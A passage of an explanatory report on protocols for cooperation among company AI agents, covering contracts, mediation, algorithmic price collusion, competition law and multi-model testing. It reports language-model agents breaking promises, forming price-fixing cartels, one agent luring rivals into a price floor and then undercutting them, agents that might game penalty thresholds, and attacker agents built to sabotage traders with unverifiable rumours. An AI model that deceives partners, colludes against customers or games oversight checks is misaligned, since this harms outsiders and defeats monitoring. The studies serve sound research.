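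Contracts also protected a model that kept most of its promises from one that didn't. Wyse and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 with the smaller Qwen model on boards where each needed the other. When Qwen moved first without a contract, it broke 96 of its 102 promises, and GPT-4.1 averaged 3 points to Qwen's 52. With the tile contract in code, GPT-4.1 averaged 49 and Qwen 65, so Qwen also scored higher than it had when it broke its promises.

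These results come from one run per board for each model except GPT-4.1, which had five. Stronger models may also negotiate more complete contracts. Enforcement in the experiment was perfect because software could track every move and take any chip.

### Cases the contract doesn't cover

The players who stopped trading had treated an incomplete contract as a complete one. Real contracts are nearly always incomplete, because the parties can't foresee every case or verify everything that matters.

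Suppose the data-sharing contract can check that each company sent a file on time but can't check how carefully it prepared the file. Careful preparation lowers the sender's payoff by another 1 and raises the recipient's by another 2. If both companies comply carelessly, each gets 2. If both are careful, each gets 3. If only one is careful, the careful company gets 1 and the other gets 4. The contract has raised each company's payoff from 1 to 2 but left them in a new social dilemma with the same structure as the old one.

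Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) formalize this observation in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*. For each situation that might arise, they compare the highest possible total payoff with the total in the best equilibrium that self-interested agents can reach under a given set of rules. They call the average difference the cooperation gap. They prove that, under their assumptions, no set of rules available to the protocol designers can bring the gap below a fixed minimum greater than zero.

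The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The rules can depend only on what the enforcer can verify. If two situations look the same to the enforcer, the same rule applies to both.
2. Some situations that look the same call for different actions. For example, sending data is best on an ordinary day, but withholding it is best on a day when hackers are reading the recipient's files.
3. Whatever rules the designers choose, there is some chance of a situation in which none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium.

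The last assumption, that self-interested agents sometimes can't reach a best outcome in equilibrium, is close to the conclusion itself. If it holds, their average result must fall short of the best, and the proof takes only a few lines. A protocol designer needs to know whether it holds in a particular market. Huang and colleagues accept that it fails when a contract can cover every case, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. They claim only that no "realistic" set of rules can remove the loss, though the conference abstract of *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* uses the word "common" instead.

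An imperfect measurement can sometimes close the gap. Suppose careless files lead to a customer complaint 30% of the time and careful ones 10%, and the contract makes the sender pay the recipient 6 for each complaint. Carelessness saves a company 1 but adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 to its expected payments, so both companies prepare their files carefully. Each pays and receives 0.6 on average, so the payments cancel out and each gets 3. This works only if the recipient can't invent complaints and both companies can tolerate sometimes paying for a complaint even though they were careful. Companies should therefore look for a correlated fact they can put in a contract before concluding that the contract can't cover something.

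### Agents that care about the group

Where no such fact exists, Huang and colleagues propose building agents that value the group's payoff as well as their own. Their agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the total payoff of everyone involved. In the example, careful work lowers its company's payoff by 1 and raises the total by 1, so the agent will be careful if λ is at least 1. The agent must then count a rival's payoff at least half as much as its own company's, which is a lot to ask of a competitor's agent.

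They also prove that concern for the group never destroys an efficient equilibrium. In a strict social dilemma without contracts, every party does better under full cooperation than in any equilibrium among selfish agents. But if a rival's agent is careful, a company still earns more by using a selfish one, 4 instead of 3 in the example. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that one selfish agent can make cooperation collapse, and suggest that agents could inspect each other's code for this concern before working together. Their response to incomplete contracts therefore depends on something like readable programs and a way to check that the program shown is the one running.

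Their experiments fit the theory but can't settle this problem. Five models played versions of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player also chose a level of effort that the contract's terms couldn't depend on. The table shows the average share of the best possible total payoff that the players achieved.

| Instructions to the agents | No contract | Contract without enforcement | Contract enforced by code |
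|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither instruction | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Under enforced contracts, agents with selfish instructions cooperated 82% of the time on the observable action, but they lost most of the possible gain by putting in little hidden effort. When there was no hidden effort, the gap between selfish and group-minded agents shrank from 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

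The near-perfect scores in the bottom row mostly show that models follow instructions, since the prompt told them to maximise the total. The middle row is more surprising, because an agreement that nobody would enforce raised the score from 9% to 89%. A company can't count on its rivals' agents to behave this way, because the rivals will presumably tell them to put their own company first. Most models also give little weight to others' interests by default. Huang and colleagues estimated λ at or near zero for every model except GPT-4o, which was also the exception in Tewolde and colleagues' single-round games.

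A second experiment showed that agents can also write contracts that are too strict. Groups of agents shared a fish pond over several months and could agree on limits to the catch. Even when they knew exactly how fast the fish would recover, they often set limits far below what the pond could sustain. Selfish agents achieved 65% efficiency with enforced contracts and 84% without any. The agents renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which their contract was provably inefficient.

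Companies can guard against this by giving every contract an expiry date and requiring their agents to review it whenever conditions change by more than an agreed amount. The contract should also state that agents may make further deals on anything it doesn't cover, so that they don't mistake it for the whole agreement. For unforeseen cases, Huang and colleagues point to an older idea, the Ricardian contract, in which the parties write binding terms in ordinary language and software carries them out as far as it can. If the software and the text conflict, a court follows the text. Software would handle routine cases quickly, but the companies would still need a judge they both trust for the rest.

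## Protecting people outside the agreement

Two companies can sign a contract, enforce it perfectly and still harm people who never signed it. For example, the payoff table for the data-sharing companies also applies to pricing, with "cooperate" meaning keeping the price high and "defect" meaning cutting it. A company does best if it alone cuts its price, because it wins its rival's customers, but both do better if both keep the price high than if both cut it.

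The earlier arithmetic still holds. If the companies have at least an even chance of meeting again after each round, the threat of permanent retaliation sustains the high price. A contract under which a price-cutter pays its rival 1.5 makes charging the high price the dominant strategy even in a single round. The table below adds assumed payoffs for customers.

| | Both companies together | Customers, if cooperating means sharing data | Customers, if cooperating means a high price |
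|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| One cooperates | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Neither cooperates | 2 | 0 | 5 |

Sharing data among the companies raises the total for everyone from 2 to 6, while keeping the price high lowers it from 7 to 4. A protocol can pass the tests of efficiency, stability and participation in both cases, because those tests cover only the companies that take part.

Competitors collude when they coordinate to raise their profits at other people's expense. The collusion is tacit if they do it without making an agreement.

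### High prices without an agreement

Programs could collude before language models existed. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that programs using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, produced less and earned more than firms in a competitive market would. Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that such programs could also keep prices high by punishing price cuts. But these programs needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them. Many other algorithms don't collude. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven standard learning algorithms in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. After 10 million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings had settled at competitive prices.

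Language models come already trained, and they reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for two firms with similar products. Each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written for itself. It was told to maximise long-run profit and could communicate with its rival only through prices. Over 42 runs of 300 periods, the agents typically ended up charging well above the competitive price. When Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices. This suggests that the agents probably kept prices high partly to avoid retaliation.

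In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Small changes to the prompt can change prices, but not always as a company would expect. Telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits, which should make retaliation less of a deterrent, left the average price almost unchanged. Asking an agent about its intentions isn't useful either, since ChatGPT told the researchers that it would not help them collude.

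A company's technical choices can matter as much as its prompt. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model agents could keep prices high if they saw every recent price and set a new one each period. Agents moved towards the competitive price if they saw only a summary of past results and chose a range of prices to draw from every 25 periods. These setups differ in several ways, so the summary may not explain the whole difference. Hiding rivals' prices from one agent isn't a reliable fix. In some mixed markets, one agent kept its price high, the other learned to sell just below it, and both prices stayed above cost.

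Having more competitors may limit collusion, though the evidence is mixed. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that patient language-model agents raised prices by 22% with two firms, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), five GPT-4 agents choosing how much to produce still kept prices above the competitive level. Companies competing to improve their agents could make collusion worse. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that prompts optimised for profit made tacit collusion more stable, and that the effect carried over to new markets.

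Agents that can talk to each other sometimes collude openly. In *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, sellers' agents used a message channel to propose minimum prices and take turns winning. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of a business simulation, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of another Andon Labs simulation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were competing sellers. All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. A protocol that punished every broken promise would have punished Sol for that price cut, the only thing it did that helped customers. Protocols should therefore not enforce promises about the prices that companies charge outsiders.

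### A published ladder of penalties

Protocol designers can also use penalties against collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market from *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin and colleagues, 2024). In that market, two firms each decide how much of two products to make. Lin and colleagues found that each firm's agent tended to take over one product and leave the other to its rival.

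Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents only had to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion. In the third, a public file, which the researchers call a governance graph, set out the states a firm could be in (active, warned, fined or suspended) and what would move it between them. Conventional software checked output for warning signs, such as a firm concentrating on one product, and applied the rules automatically. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and firms that changed their behaviour could regain good standing. The software recorded every step in a log that nobody could rewrite.

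| | No rules | Written ban | Published penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference overall, and for GPT-5 Mini the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The penalties lowered the score for all six combinations of models. Three of the combinations paired models from different makers, and without rules these pairs colluded about as much as identical models did. Companies therefore can't rely on a variety of suppliers to keep a market competitive. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* did find that mixing language models with Q-learning programs prevented lasting collusion, but a language model differs much more from a Q-learning program than from another language model.

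The penalties did not deter all the behavior that the software treated as collusion. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. The fines themselves caused part of the fall in profit, so the fall doesn't measure how much customers gained.

A bigger problem is that the collusion score doesn't measure harm to customers. It uses the same two measures that can trigger a fine, which are how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product. In Lin and colleagues' market, the price of a product is 100 minus half its total output. Each firm makes one product at a cost of 40 a unit and the other at 50. Firms that chose their output independently would make a total of about 73 units of each product, and the price would be about 63. A monopolist would make 60 and charge 70. But the agents often settled on about 80 units of one product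 and 5 of the other. If both firms do this in opposite products, the total output of each product is about 85 and the price is about 57.5. Customers pay less than they would under independent competition, yet this pattern scores as severe collusion.

The main results don't include prices, so they can't show whether customers were better off under the penalties. The experiment had only two firms, which couldn't message each other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game fixed thresholds.

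Ng and Shen adapted the same ladder for their barter market to penalize cheating instead of collusion. In one run of each condition, honest agents earned 1,288 with the ladder, 1,209 without it and 1,556 with a mediator. The ladder spread the gains most evenly. But these figures cover only the traders, and the simulated market had no outsiders to measure.

### What rivals may agree on

US competition law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under the per se rule, courts treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or divide up customers as illegal, whatever benefits the companies claim. For most other agreements, including most technical standards, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits similar agreements.

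Neither system generally prohibits a company from independently watching and matching its rivals' prices. Companies whose agents reach high prices independently may therefore avoid liability under both. Companies that sign a protocol are in a weaker legal position because they have made an agreement, and any rule in the protocol that keeps prices high would be part of it.

In his May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, Daniel Glad, a criminal enforcement official at the US Justice Department, warned companies that the per se rule applies when competitors agree to stop competing "through architecture" or through information sharing, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases*. A speech doesn't make law, and A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI-powered pricing tools* notes that no court has yet tested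 criminal liability for using pricing algorithms.

The civil cases have gone further. According to Mondaq's *Collusion by Code*, the Justice Department argued in March 2025 that the per se rule can apply to competitors who share a pricing algorithm, even if they don't always use it the same way. That case was about the health-insurance firm MultiPlan. In November 2025, the department reached a settlement that bars RealPage, which sells software for setting rents, from using real-time, detailed pricing data.

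The operator of Eturas, a Lithuanian travel-booking system, messaged travel agencies about a cap on online discounts and then built the cap into its software. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that agencies that knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves from it. A company could face the same problem if its AI agent receives such a message and nobody reads it.

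Technical standards are much safer if they cover only how agents deal with each other, such as message formats, signatures and the moment when an offer becomes binding. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a standard will normally not restrict competition if it meets four conditions:

1. Participation in setting it is unrestricted.
2. The procedure for adopting it is transparent.
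3. Nobody has an obligation to comply with it.
4. Everyone can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

A standard that fails one of these conditions needs a closer look, but it isn't automatically illegal. Penalties have to fit the third condition. A protocol can probably penalise a company for breaking the rules of a deal it chose to make under the protocol. A penalty for making deals elsewhere or using a competing protocol would be much harder to defend.

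Open meetings don't protect outsiders if one side can pack them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit recruited people to attend a standards meeting and vote to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. The US Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied to their conduct.

### When exclusion becomes a boycott

Members of the Fashion Originators' Guild, an American association of dress designers and manufacturers, refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Guild inspected its members' books, ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke its rules. In 1941, the Supreme Court ruled the scheme illegal and said it would be illegal even if the copying was unlawful. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in 2013 about three Slovak banks that agreed to close the accounts of a currency dealer. The banks argued that the dealer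 was operating illegally, but the court considered this irrelevant.

US courts don't treat every exclusion as automatically illegal. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buyers' cooperative had expelled a member without a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the per se rule applied only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that businesses needed to compete. Excluding a company from a small protocol with many alternatives therefore carries less legal risk than excluding it from one that every customer's agent uses.

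The rule that a company loses its good standing if it trades with an excluded one resembles the Guild's boycott. The companies can reduce the risk by limiting the rule to deals made through the protocol. They can publish verified findings and let each company decide whether to trade with the violator elsewhere.

This makes exclusion a weaker deterrent. In the earlier example, if an excluded company can recover 1.2 of the 2 it loses each round by trading outside the protocol, the expected loss from a violation falls from 3.6 to 1.44. The companies may need a larger deposit to make up the difference.

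### A procedure for protocol designers

Suppose the two couriers want to open their route-sharing protocol to others. They should first list everyone it could affect who has no agent in it, such as parcel recipients, the shops that send parcels, drivers, and couriers that haven't joined. For each group, they should write down what would count as harm, for example higher charges for shops or lost shifts for drivers.

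Most people outside the agreement can't attend meetings, so they need representatives. A consumer organisation could speak for households and a union for drivers. A large retailer would represent households poorly, because it may negotiate a discount for itself while everyone else pays more. Each representative should see the audited results and be able to delay a rule change until someone has assessed its effects. The companies should pay for this through a fixed levy, so that they can't cut off the money when a representative objects.

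The next step is to limit what agents may exchange.

| Information | Who may see it |
|---|---|
| Parcels to be combined into one route | The software that plans the route; each courier sees only the parcels it will carry |
| Offers within a deal | The agents making that deal, and a judge if there is a dispute |
| Current or planned charges to customers | No competitor, unless the charges are already public |
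| Established violations of the protocol | Everyone |

Fixed message fields are safer than free text because agents can't use them to propose a minimum price. But agents can still signal through public prices, as those in Fish and colleagues' study could. Members should therefore also tell an auditor which prices their agents see and how often they change their own.

The companies then need to measure outsiders' welfare. Fish and colleagues published the demand formula for their market, so anyone can calculate what collusion costs its customers. If both firms raise their price from 1.47 to 1.92, their combined profit rises by about 23 a period and their customers lose about 39. The difference of 16 is a net loss, mostly from purchases that no longer happen.

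Real companies rarely know the demand formula, but they can still estimate the loss. It is at least the price rise times the number of units customers still buy, and at most the price rise times the number they bought before. In this example, sales fall from about 94 to 73, so the loss is between 0.45 × 73 and 0.45 × 94, or about 33 to 42.

The companies should compare charges and delivery times with those in similar cities that don't use the protocol, because higher fuel costs could raise charges everywhere. If charges rise by 8% in cities with the protocol and by 5% elsewhere, the protocol may account for the extra 3 percentage points. The companies should decide before launch how large a gap would lead them to suspend a rule.

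A drop in coordination doesn't by itself show that customers are better off. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a pilot in which GPT-6-Luna agents colluded in 3 of 5 two-firm markets. When the researchers replaced one firm's agent with a fresh one, prices usually left the range that counted as collusion, but only because the new agent charged more. The other two markets never counted as collusive because their prices stayed above the monopoly level.

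Finally, the companies should publish the conditions for joining and apply them to everyone. A newcomer might have to pass a technical test and pay the same deposit as existing members of its size. Members shouldn't vote on whether to admit a competitor, and a rejected company should get written reasons and an independent appeal.

### Limits that block useful coordination

Companies will object that these limits also prevent cooperation that would help customers. Small couriers, for example, may need to pool information to compete with a large one. Companies can use a shared log to catch a courier that hides a parcel, but a cartel can also use one to catch a member that cuts its price. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention the "boundary problem" of telling harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation, and their own score shows how easily a measure can fail to distinguish the two.

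Companies can often see more clearly what to share if they ask which facts a particular task requires. To plan a shared route, the software used by the couriers on the ring road needed both companies' addresses, but nobody needed to know what either charged its customers. If the couriers still compete on price, part of the saving from the shared route should reach customers. Logging only hashes of messages keeps members from seeing each other's prices.

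Under EU law, an agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it improves production or distribution, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and doesn't eliminate competition. Measuring outsiders' welfare would help companies show that consumers got their fair share.

Some useful coordination will still be lost. Couriers that shared forecasts of their spare capacity could run fewer half-empty vans, but each could also use the forecasts to work out when it could safely raise its charges. After taking legal advice, the couriers could try giving the forecasts only to the planning software, in one city for a few months. If charges there rise faster than in comparison cities, the trial should end, even if every courier is earning more.

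## Testing the protocol with agents from different makers

A trial in one city puts real parcels at risk, so the couriers should first simulate the protocol with agents from several makers. Even with a proof that no company gains by departing from a recommended strategy, a language model may fail to find that strategy, or may find it but be paired with a model that hasn't.

A reasonable test has six steps:

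1. Run the interaction without the mechanism, meaning the contract, mediator or shared record that is supposed to produce cooperation. Later runs count as a success only if they beat this baseline.
2. Play every agent against every other, including copies of itself. Six agents make 36 pairs if the two roles differ, and 56 different groups of three.
3. Repeat the runs with partners that change from round to round.
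4. Let the agents that earn most become more common, and see what the population turns into.
5. Add agents that try to exploit the rules.
6. In every run, record total welfare (including that of outsiders), each company's payoff compared with its outside option, and uptake, which is the share of deals that use the mechanism. After hostile agents arrive, also count the rounds until payoffs recover.

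### What copies of one agent can hide

The easiest test is to run an agent against copies of itself, but the results may be a poor guide to how it treats other agents. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and puts 0, 2 or 4 of them into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, they all lose everything with probability p. Each player keeps 20 if everyone contributes an equal share of the 120, and 40(1 − p) on average if nobody contributes, so the group gains from reaching the target only when p is above 1/2.

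When copies of one model played together, four of the five models paid about 20 each at every positive level of risk (p). Four also paid when p was 0 and a contribution could only lose them money. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of their games when p was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1. The models' payments looked like cooperation but seem to have been habit. When the prompt stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, most of the models paid much less at zero risk.

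Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round, and because the Gemini agents had contributed exactly their shares, a shortfall of 2 units was enough to make the group fail. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 could still reach the target with the same partner because they contributed slightly more than their shares. A protocol with a joint target should therefore set shares that add up to slightly more than the target.

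Testers should also include partners that follow a fixed script, so that they can calculate the best reply and compare it with the agent's. For example, if five partners always pay 4, they fill the pool alone and the sixth player should pay nothing. In 1,000 games with scripted partners, Huynh and colleagues found perfect play in only 186, and in all of those the best reply happened to be the equal share. An agent that plays perfectly only in such cases may do well in a demonstration, but its owner will probably replace it after seeing how much it gives away.

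### Four dilemmas and six models

The most systematic comparison of mechanisms so far is CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues. It uses four social dilemmas:

- The prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the data-sharing game.
- In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put 1 into a pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.5 and divide it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of what it puts in.
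- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, both sellers receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower price, plus 2 for the seller that named it and minus 2 for the other. Naming 4 against a rival's 5 earns 6, and the same reasoning leads both sellers down to 2.
- In the trust game, an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the investor invests and the partner shares, and 4 if neither does. A partner that keeps everything gets 20 and leaves the investor with nothing.

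The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each had instructions to maximise its own points. The researchers ran every match-up three times, which produced over 50,000 decisions.

Under repetition, there was an 80% chance of another round with the same partner, and players could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, the partner changed each round, and players saw either the new partner's own record or a longer record that also covered that partner's past partners. For mediation and contracts, players each proposed a rule, voted for as many proposals as they liked, and then decided whether to use the winning one.

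The payoffs in the table are scaled so that 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average payoff after the best-scoring models had spread.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
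| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, own record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts have the highest average, but nearly all of their lead over mediation comes from the public goods game. That game has three players, and a typical mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates, so if one model doesn't delegate, the mediator won't cooperate on behalf of the other two. In the trust game, plain repetition beat both contracts and mediation. The most relevant column for a company is the game that most resembles its own business. For a courier that delivers first and is paid later, that is probably the trust game.

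The averages also combine very different results for individual agents. Under contracts, the version of Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. In the public goods game, Claude earned 0.85 points with contracts and 1.04 with no mechanism. The margin of error on the 0.85 figure is 0.62, so the difference may be due to chance. But a company whose agent lost money under the protocol would leave, whatever the average was, so testers need to check the participation condition for each company separately.

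Changing partners hurt cooperation most. Under reputation, every model except the two Geminis defected at least half the time in the opening round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before anyone had a record to punish. A longer expected future also lowered payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter record, the average fell from 1.54 to 1.32 points as the continuation probability (δ) rose from 0.7 to 0.9. Future punishment should deter defection more as δ rises, so the models were evidently not weighing it correctly. Detecting this problem requires testing more than one value of δ.

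### Possible cooperation and actual cooperation

In theory, the models could have done better. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts and mediators can each sustain in equilibrium any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. The same is true of repetition and the longer form of reputation if δ is high enough.

The proof uses the same version of grim trigger each time, in which players choose the better outcome and return to the old equilibrium if anyone deviates. For contracts, the proof extends the data-sharing contract to any number of players, so that each player that does its part collects a payment from every other player.

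The experiment's settings made defection unprofitable under this plan. A player that defects in the prisoner's dilemma gains 1, then loses 1 in each of at least three later rounds, because its defection stays in the record that long. With δ at 0.8, the expected loss is at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95. In the trust game, the partner gains 10 by keeping the money and loses at least 6 × 1.95, or about 11.7. Full cooperation was therefore an equilibrium in both games, but the models' average of 0.59 under repetition fell short of it.

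The guarantee is weaker when players can see only a few past rounds, or only a partner's own record. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, but it may depend on a threat that players would not want to carry out. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under all these mechanisms, so the theorem doesn't predict which equilibrium companies' agents will reach.

### Letting the best earners spread

Companies will drop agents that earn little and copy those that earn more. Replicator dynamics, which comes from evolutionary biology, is a simple model of this. It starts with a share of the population for each type of agent and works out what each type earns on average against the current mix. Types that earn more than the average grow, the others shrink, and the calculation repeats. In CoopEval's version, if type i has share xᵢ and earns fᵢ, its next share is

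xᵢ e^(0.1 fᵢ) ÷ (the sum of xⱼ e^(0.1 fⱼ) over all types j).

Suppose half of the agents in the data-sharing game always cooperate and half always defect. Cooperators earn 1 on average and defectors earn 2, so after one step the cooperators' share is 47.5%. Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators in any mix, so the cooperators' share keeps falling, and after 50 steps it is below 1%.

Repetition changes the calculation. Let δ be 0.8, so that a pair expects five rounds, and replace the cooperators with agents that play grim trigger. Two of these earn 2 a round. A defector that meets one gets 3 and then 1 in every later round, an average of 1.4, while its victim averages 0.8. Two defectors earn 1 each. If x is the share of grim-trigger agents, they earn more than defectors when

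2x + 0.8(1 − x) > 1.4x + (1 − x), which means x > 1/4.

Above that share they take over, and everyone ends up with 2 a round. Below it they die out, and everyone ends up with 1.

Tewolde and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of selection, starting with equal shares of the six models. Cooperation became almost complete under repetition, mediation and contracts, while payoffs without a mechanism fell even closer to zero. This is encouraging because the models that cooperated under these three mechanisms also earned the most. But at the start, the models already collected more than half of the possible gain under each mechanism. Testers should also begin with populations in which 80% or 90% of the agents defect, since a new protocol may well launch in a market like that.

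A model that does well early can do poorly once the mix of agents changes. In one public goods run with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at the start and the second-lowest at the end, probably because the agents it profited from had become rare. A company that chooses a model based on its first month's results could lose money later.

Selection without a mechanism usually leads to poor outcomes in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies under selfish or public-spirited instructions, then turn them into code. They simulated 512 users who tended to copy the models and instructions of users with higher payoffs. In groups of 64, selfish instructions took over, and total payoffs in the three games settled at 4%, 15% and 23% of the possible range, compared with 57% to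 91% in groups of four. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that cooperative tendencies survived selection in populations of 12.

The number of competitors also affects which agent selection favours. In the common-pool game, whoever contributes least within a group always does better than the rest of the group. When the whole population was one group of six, selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. When Huynh and colleagues drew random groups from a population of 30, selection favoured the Gemini model that contributed exactly its share, as long as the risk was moderate or high. A market with two couriers could need a different protocol from one with thirty, so a test should use roughly as many companies as the market will have.

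### A market with hostile traders

Unlike the agents above, some of the agents in Ng and Shen's simulated market set out to sabotage the others. The market has three goods. Each of the 18 honest agents can make only one of them, at a cost of 1 per unit, and gains 3 from each unit it consumes of the other two, so it has to barter. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. Stocks lose 20% each round, which makes hoarding a poor defence. Each agent can trade only with its seven to nine neighbours.

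All the agents could talk and remember how their partners had behaved. Seven of the eight conditions added a mechanism. One mechanism not described in earlier sections was a court, where filing a complaint cost 1 and a guilty agent paid 5, including 3 to the victim. Simple programs that always cheated joined the traders after rounds 50, 100 and 150, eventually making up 16 of the 34. The table shows what the average honest agent earned.

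| | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 51–100, 4 cheats | Rounds 101–150, 8 cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Cutting links to cheats | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Published ladder of penalties | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |
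| Reputation scores | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Court | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

Mediation did best in every period. Delegating to the mediator was free, and agents did so for 58% of trades. No agent cheated in the other 42%. Agents may have traded directly only with partners they already trusted.

Four of the seven mechanisms left honest agents worse off than talk alone, even in the first 50 rounds, when there was nobody to defend against. Without the talk-only baseline, a tester could have seen steady earnings under contracts and concluded that the contracts were working.

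Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats with language-model agents whose only goal was to harm the others, and revised the attackers' instructions five times to make the attacks more effective. The strongest version made honest traders suspicious of each other with accusations that nobody could check, and wasted their time with insincere offers. It cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350. In the 50 rounds after the attackers first arrived, trade among honest agents fell by 28.5%. But earnings stayed positive in every round, and recovered within 10 to 20 rounds after each new group of attackers arrived.

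These figures are less certain than they look, because each comes from a single run. The first, clumsy version of the attack raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. The attackers may have given them more partners to trade with, but the gain could also be chance, as could some of the 13.3% loss. Ng and Shen define a mechanism as robust if, under the strongest attack, honest agents earn more with it than without it, but they report no run of that attack without the mechanism. They also tested the language-model attackers only against mediation, so the other mechanisms might have performed better or much worse.

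The strongest attack depended on free-text messages. Fixed message fields would leave an attacker little room for rumours.

### Why the two studies disagree about contracts

Contracts ranked first in CoopEval, but in the market they did worse than talk alone. Part of the reason is how much the agents cooperated without contracts. CoopEval's players met once and nearly always defected without a contract, so contracts could add almost the whole gain from cooperation. The traders in the market dealt with the same neighbours for 200 rounds and already cooperated fairly well. Similarly, in CT-Bench, contracts in code helped only the models that had done badly without them.

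The procedure also had more steps in the market. CoopEval's players chose one contract and then played one game under it, while the traders had to propose, review, sign and carry out a separate contract for each deal. Of 4,817 contracts, partners rejected 723 and let another 725 expire unanswered.

The penalty may have been badly designed too. An agent that broke a contract paid 6, however much it had promised to deliver. If it withheld three units and bartered them elsewhere, it could gain goods worth 9. CoopEval's players could choose payments to fit the game, and most of their proposals made cooperation stable. In the trust game, however, every model except Claude wrote a working contract only 50% to 67% of the time. That game most resembles a trade, so the two studies' findings may be closer than they appear from the headline results.

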